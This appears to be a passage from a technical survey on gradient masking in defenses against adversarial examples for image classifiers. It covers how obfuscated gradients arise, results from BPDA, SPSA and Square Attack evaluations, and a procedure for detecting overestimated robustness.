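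### How gradients become useless

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defense can spoil gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense contains a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. The rounded image is a staircase function of the original, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, and PGD has no gradient to follow. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) uses a staircase function to show that masking also causes errors in CLEVER, a method that estimates how large a perturbation a network can withstand.

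Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomize the network or its input. Each gradient is computed for one random draw, so a step that helps the attack on that draw may not help on the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations, such as a defense that cleans up the image in a long loop before classifying it. To compute the gradient, the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.8, the gradient ends up at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times its original size.

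A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, without any special component. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned gradients that pointed the wrong way. Carlini and colleagues warn that this can happen when adversarial training uses a weak attack, such as a single gradient step.

A finite probe can succeed in some of these cases because it measures the loss over a distance, whereas a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point. As a toy example, suppose the loss along some line is

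$$L(t) = -t + 0.001\,\sin(10{,}000\,t)$$

The loss falls steadily, with a ripple of only 0.001. But its derivative is −1 + 10 cos(10,000t), which swings between −11 and 9 and has the wrong sign at 47% of points. A central difference with a probe of length 0.01 differs from the overall slope of −1 by at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, so it always gives a slope between −1.1 and −0.9.

The probe has to be large compared with the scale of whatever spoils the gradient. In the rounding example, neighbouring levels are 0.067 apart, so raising one pixel value by 0.0001 almost never changes the rounded image, and a finite difference is as useless as the gradient. The Square Attack changes values by 2ε, or 0.063 at a radius of 8/255, which moves most of them to a different level. It also compares two losses instead of estimating a slope, which is why Andriushchenko and colleagues expect gradient masking to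 affect attacks based on finite differences but not their own.

### The defenses of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 whose creators argued that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The table gives four examples. The "before" column shows accuracy under the strongest attack that the defense's creators had tried.

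| Defense | Problem with the gradient | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros), CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression, ImageNet | Shattered, some also random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more probable images), CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

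These were adaptive attacks that still used gradients. Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to overcome shattered gradients. The attacker runs the defended network forward as usual, but on the backward pass replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation. If the step barely changes the image, the approximation can be the identity function. They handled randomness with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws.

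Black-box results had already shown that the white-box attack used to evaluate one of these defenses was too weak. A version of thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its creators' white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made on a different network, without any information about the defended network's weights. BPDA then reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

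Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time, using SPSA. Their end-to-end attack on PixelDefend, on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, reduced its accuracy from 75% to 10%, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues obtained with BPDA. The 75% comes from single-step adversarial examples made on the undefended network rather than from PGD, because vanishing gradients made an end-to-end gradient attack impractical. The comparison therefore shows that the original test was too weak, but it doesn't show directly that SPSA beats PGD.

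The SPSA attack took up to 100 steps of 8,192 samples each, or about 800,000 samples per image, and each sample had to go through PixelDefend's slow clean-up. This required so much computation that Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images. They point out that the computation required is itself a form of obscurity, since a longer search might find more adversarial examples.

SPSA also reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier behind JPEG compression from 15% to 0% at a radius of 2/255. The same paper broke two other defenses with gradients alone. One was an autoencoder, a network that tries to remove the perturbation before classification. With it, the classifier kept 75% accuracy against examples made on the undefended network. But the whole system was differentiable and its gradients were usable, so PGD through all of it reduced accuracy to 0%.

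As a control, Uesato and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that they didn't suspect of masking gradients. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. Of the 1,000 images tested, SPSA alone succeeded on only 0.2% and PGD alone on about 4%, which is the normal pattern when gradients are useful.

### Random search on masked networks

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network to resist l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under the l2 norm, where masking was already known to weaken PGD. Each score-based attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives robust accuracy.

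| l2 radius | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | SimBA | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 75.8% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 58.1% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

At a radius of 2.5, PGD with 100 random starting points left 36.0% accuracy, while a single run of the Square Attack left 2.4%. Accuracy under PGD also kept falling as the number of starts grew, which was another sign that PGD overestimated the model's robustness.

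Whether a score-based attack reveals masking depends heavily on which attack is used. At a radius of 2.0, SignHunter, SimBA and Bandits all did worse than a single PGD run, so testing with only those three would have shown no sign of masking. SignHunter fails because it changes every pixel value by the same amount, which at an l2 radius of 2.5 is only 2.5/28, or 0.089, and the network had learned to withstand changes of 0.3. The same l2 radius also allows an attacker to change six pixel values by the full range, and the l2 version of the Square Attack concentrates its changes in small regions.

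Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked networks trained with two defenses that act on the logits. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of different training images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Earlier work broke both, but needed up to 10,000 restarts of PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the Square Attack a single run of up to 20,000 queries. The l-infinity radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. "Many starts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

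| Network | PGD, 1 start | PGD, many starts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

The gradients of these networks were still somewhat useful, because PGD found nearly all the adversarial examples once it had enough starting points. The Square Attack got similar results with far less computation.

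The most extreme example is post-averaging, a defense that averages predictions over random points on spheres around the image. At a radius of 8/255, its accuracy under PGD was 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, but under the Square Attack it fell to 15.8% and 0.4%.

### A masked network with nothing suspicious in it

Most of the defenses of 2018 contained an obvious cause of gradient masking, such as rounding, randomness or a long loop. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes masking in a network that has none of these. The network is an ordinary classifier with a denoiser, DnCNN, in front of it. The denoiser is fully convolutional and differentiable, and its skip connection carries the input directly to the output, which normally helps gradients flow.

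They froze the classifier and trained only this front end on adversarial examples. The learning rate was around one millionth and training lasted at most one pass through the data, so the front end stayed close to the identity function and hardly affected ordinary accuracy.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. PGD used 50 steps and five restarts. Zeroth-order PGD estimates the gradient with finite differences, and BPDA ignores the front end on the backward pass. In the ensembles, the system picks one of three networks at random each time it computes scores or a gradient. The AutoAttack column includes only AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks for the single network, but adds the Square Attack for the ensemble.

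| Network | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Zeroth-order PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | – | 1% | 3% | – |
| With front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random ensemble of three | 92% | 2% | – | 76% | 66% | – |
| Random ensemble, with front ends | 91% | 89% | 70% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The front end raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88% but made no difference to accuracy under the Square Attack. Accuracy was still 75% under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, although one of them, FAB, was supposed to cope with gradient masking. The recipe worked on every network that Boytsov and colleagues tried, including vision transformers, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

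They then looked for numerical faults by tracing the gradients of a ResNet-152 with a front end. No value was infinite or undefined. Only 10% to 30% of the values were below 0.01 in size, about the same share as in a network without a front end, though the distribution had more extreme values at both ends. This rules out the simplest kinds of shattered and vanishing gradients, but the paper doesn't establish what causes the masking.

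The paper also checks that the comparison doesn't falsely indicate gradient masking in ordinary robust networks. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, three adversarially trained ResNets without front ends kept 53%, 62% and 65% accuracy under zeroth-order PGD, and 42%, 53% and 52% under standard PGD. Standard PGD was the stronger attack on all three, as expected without gradient masking. BPDA independently confirms the masking in the network with a front end by reducing its accuracy to 0%.

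Masking was even stronger when the classifier behind the front end was adversarially trained. The next table shows the results at an attack radius of 8/255. The adaptive attack runs AutoAttack's APGD on the classifier alone, then submits the resulting images to the full system.

| Radius used to train the classifier | Single network: gradient-based attacks | Square Attack added | Adaptive attack | Ensemble: all of these attacks | Adaptive attack on ensemble |
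|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

On a single network, the Square Attack clearly exposed the masking but left accuracy 17 to 26 points higher than the adaptive attack did. A score-based attack can therefore show that a white-box result is wrong without giving a good estimate of the correct value.

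For the ensembles, even the score-based Square Attack did not reveal that the white-box results were too good. The ensemble trained at 2/255 kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks and the Square Attack together, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 18.2%. For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 network that Boytsov and colleagues list from RobustBench had 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

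AutoAttack works against some random ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles from three different kinds of adversarially trained network, without front ends. AutoAttack left these with 29% to 47% accuracy, slightly less than the average for their members under PGD (30% to 52%). Its failure against other random ensembles came from the combination of masking and randomness. AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses also leaves out the Square Attack, so a user who follows the software's advice runs only gradient-based attacks.

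### How to run the test

Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one attack that uses scores and one that uses only labels. They consider a gradient-free attack that beats the white-box attacks to be strong evidence of masking. Their advice and the experiments above suggest the following procedure:

1. Run PGD and the score-based attack on the same images, in the same norm and at the same radius, with the whole defense in place. PGD needs enough steps and several restarts, and both attacks should use the margin loss.
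2. Compare the results image by image, and count the images on which only the score-based attack succeeds.
3. Repeat the comparison over a range of radii, up to one so large that any attack should succeed.
4. Increase the budgets of both attacks until the results stop changing.
5. Design an adaptive attack for the defense, even if the first four steps reveal nothing.

The second step matters because averages can hide a failure. Suppose PGD fools 400 of 1,000 images and the Square Attack fools 350. This looks normal, but if 100 of those 350 are images on which PGD failed, PGD missed at least a tenth of the test set. Useful gradients leave very few such images. Uesato and colleagues found 0.2% in their control, and Croce and Hein's results for 16 robust CIFAR-10 networks imply at most 0.24%. Both Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if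 it survives every attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a}\; c_a(x_i)$$

Here $c_a(x_i)$ is 1 if the classifier classifies image i correctly under attack a and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives 50%, while PGD alone gives 60%.

The third step can reveal masking without any score-based attack. At an l-infinity radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give that image a single class, so its accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set can be only about 10%. At a radius of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, and accuracy should be zero. Boytsov and colleagues plotted accuracy against radius, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had recommended in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Accuracy fell quickly for ordinary adversarially trained networks but much more slowly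 for networks with front ends, which still had accuracy above zero at a radius of 1.

Athalye and colleagues list two other warning signs. A single gradient step may work better than many, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that PGD misses. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points per image. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) cautions that the list of known signs is incomplete.

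That is the reason for the fifth step. Boytsov and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to reduce several defenses to nearly zero accuracy, where AutoAttack had measured much higher accuracy. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item on their own checklist. They ask defense builders to try as hard as they can to break their own defenses and to work out why existing attacks might fail.

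### False alarms

When a score-based attack succeeds on an input where PGD fails, it proves that PGD, as configured, missed an adversarial example. The configuration may be at fault, since *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that robustness results are particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details.

In Dong, Fu and colleagues' benchmark, the score-based attack NATTACK beat the white-box attack BIM by one point on the TRADES network, but BIM was a weak baseline. Targeted APGD later did better than both on what seems to be the same network, so the network's gradients were usable.

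When a score-based attack beats PGD, PGD has missed some adversarial examples, but the network may still be robust. In Croce and Hein's tests, the Square Attack beat targeted APGD even on the MNIST network with a proven accuracy of at least 93.32%. That network was robust, although its gradients were an imperfect guide for finding adversarial examples.

When a score-based attack beats PGD, a sensible first response is to strengthen PGD with more steps, more restarts and a different loss. If this closes the gap, the gradients were usable. But PGD succeeded on the logit-pairing networks only after thousands of restarts, and whether to call that gradient masking or a weak attack depends partly on how much computation one considers reasonable. Either way, the accuracy reported from a single start was far too high.

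### When the test misses masking

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) states that gradient masking does not affect black-box attacks, because they don't use gradients. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) are slightly more careful in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, where they call score-based and label-only attacks "fairly reliable but slow". Against some defenses, these attacks are not even fairly reliable.

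Score-based attacks most often miss a model's weakness because its outputs are noisy. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that randomized models were the main class on which gradient-free attacks failed. Boytsov and colleagues tested a plain ensemble of three ResNet-18s whose only defense was the random choice of network. PGD reduced its accuracy to 2%, but the Square Attack left it at 76%. High accuracy under the Square Attack is therefore weak evidence that a randomized model is robust.

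*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) relies on this kind of evidence for the randomized CIFAR-10 defense it proposes. The defense's accuracy is 86.81% without an attack, 81.81% under the Square Attack, and 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models. The paper describes this as the expected ordering when gradients are informative. But the randomness may have weakened the Square Attack, in which case the same ordering could appear even if the gradients were badly masked. The paper also reports results for PGD with averaged gradients and for attacks transferred from another network, which are more relevant here.

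Score-based attacks also miss adversarial examples when their query budget is too small. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA for up to 300 steps on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 at a radius of 2/255. The network's accuracy was 29% with 256 samples per step, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192, so an evaluation that stopped at 256 would have overstated its robustness. Boytsov and colleagues' zeroth-order PGD was weaker still on ImageNet, where it left an undefended vision transformer with 60% accuracy after ten steps.

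Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, used SPSA to check a robust ImageNet network for gradient masking. They ran targeted attacks at a radius of 16/255, with 100 steps of 4,096 samples. SPSA succeeded on about 2% of images for their own network and for both comparison networks, while long PGD runs succeeded on 25% to 56%, depending on the network. They took SPSA's failure to beat PGD as further evidence against masking, though they conceded the differences between the networks under SPSA weren't very informative. Because SPSA almost never succeeded, we also can't learn much about the gradients from its results.

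The remaining misses come from the scores themselves. Uesato and colleagues point out that replacing a network's softmax with a hard maximum, which outputs 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest, makes the network non-differentiable without removing any adversarial examples. This stops PGD, but it also stops every attack that follows small changes in the scores. Label-only attacks still work. They are slow, but Carlini and colleagues note that a defense has fewer ways to block them by accident.

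Javeri and colleagues recommend their Gradient Confusion Defense for security-critical uses, partly because it is deterministic. The check can therefore fail on deterministic models too. The distorted scores misdirect the Square Attack, so its low success rate is no evidence that PGD's result on the same system can be trusted.

A tester who owns the model can avoid most of these problems. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that attacks succeed when the randomness is fixed to a single value. For a random ensemble, this means attacking one member at a time. The Square Attack reduced a single ResNet-18 with a front end to 1% accuracy. If a defense alters the model's output scores, the tester can run the attack on the original logits.

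### Recent cases

The clearest recent evidence of white-box results that are too good came from related checks rather than score-based attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applies adversarial attacks to classifiers for paper ballots. On one ResNet-20, an iterative gradient attack left accuracy at 16% at an l-infinity radius of 255/255, which allows any image, so accuracy should be zero. PGD and APGD also failed to reach zero with the cross-entropy loss. The paper attributes this to masking and concentrates on improving APGD. The failures depended on the loss, which shows how hard it can be to distinguish masking from poorly chosen settings.

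*Keep It Real* (2025) studies defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One defense, based on a compression model called Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defense, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. The black-box attack was a form of PGD, so it probably used gradients from another model rather than the defended model's scores. The same reasoning still applies, because the black-box attacker had less information and did better than the attacker using the defense's own gradients.

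The same paper found no such reversal for a different compression defense that produces more realistic images. White-box PGD was the best or nearly the best attack on it at most radii. At 16/255, BPDA sometimes did better, which a comparison at a single small radius would have missed. The paper interprets this as a sign that masking increases when the perturbed images no longer resemble the training data.

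The Square Attack is now a common part of such evaluations. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), for example, uses it alongside PGD, AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks and transferred examples to test classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. Including it makes sense because a training method that mainly disrupts gradient-based optimization should lower PGD's success rate whether or not adversarial examples remain.
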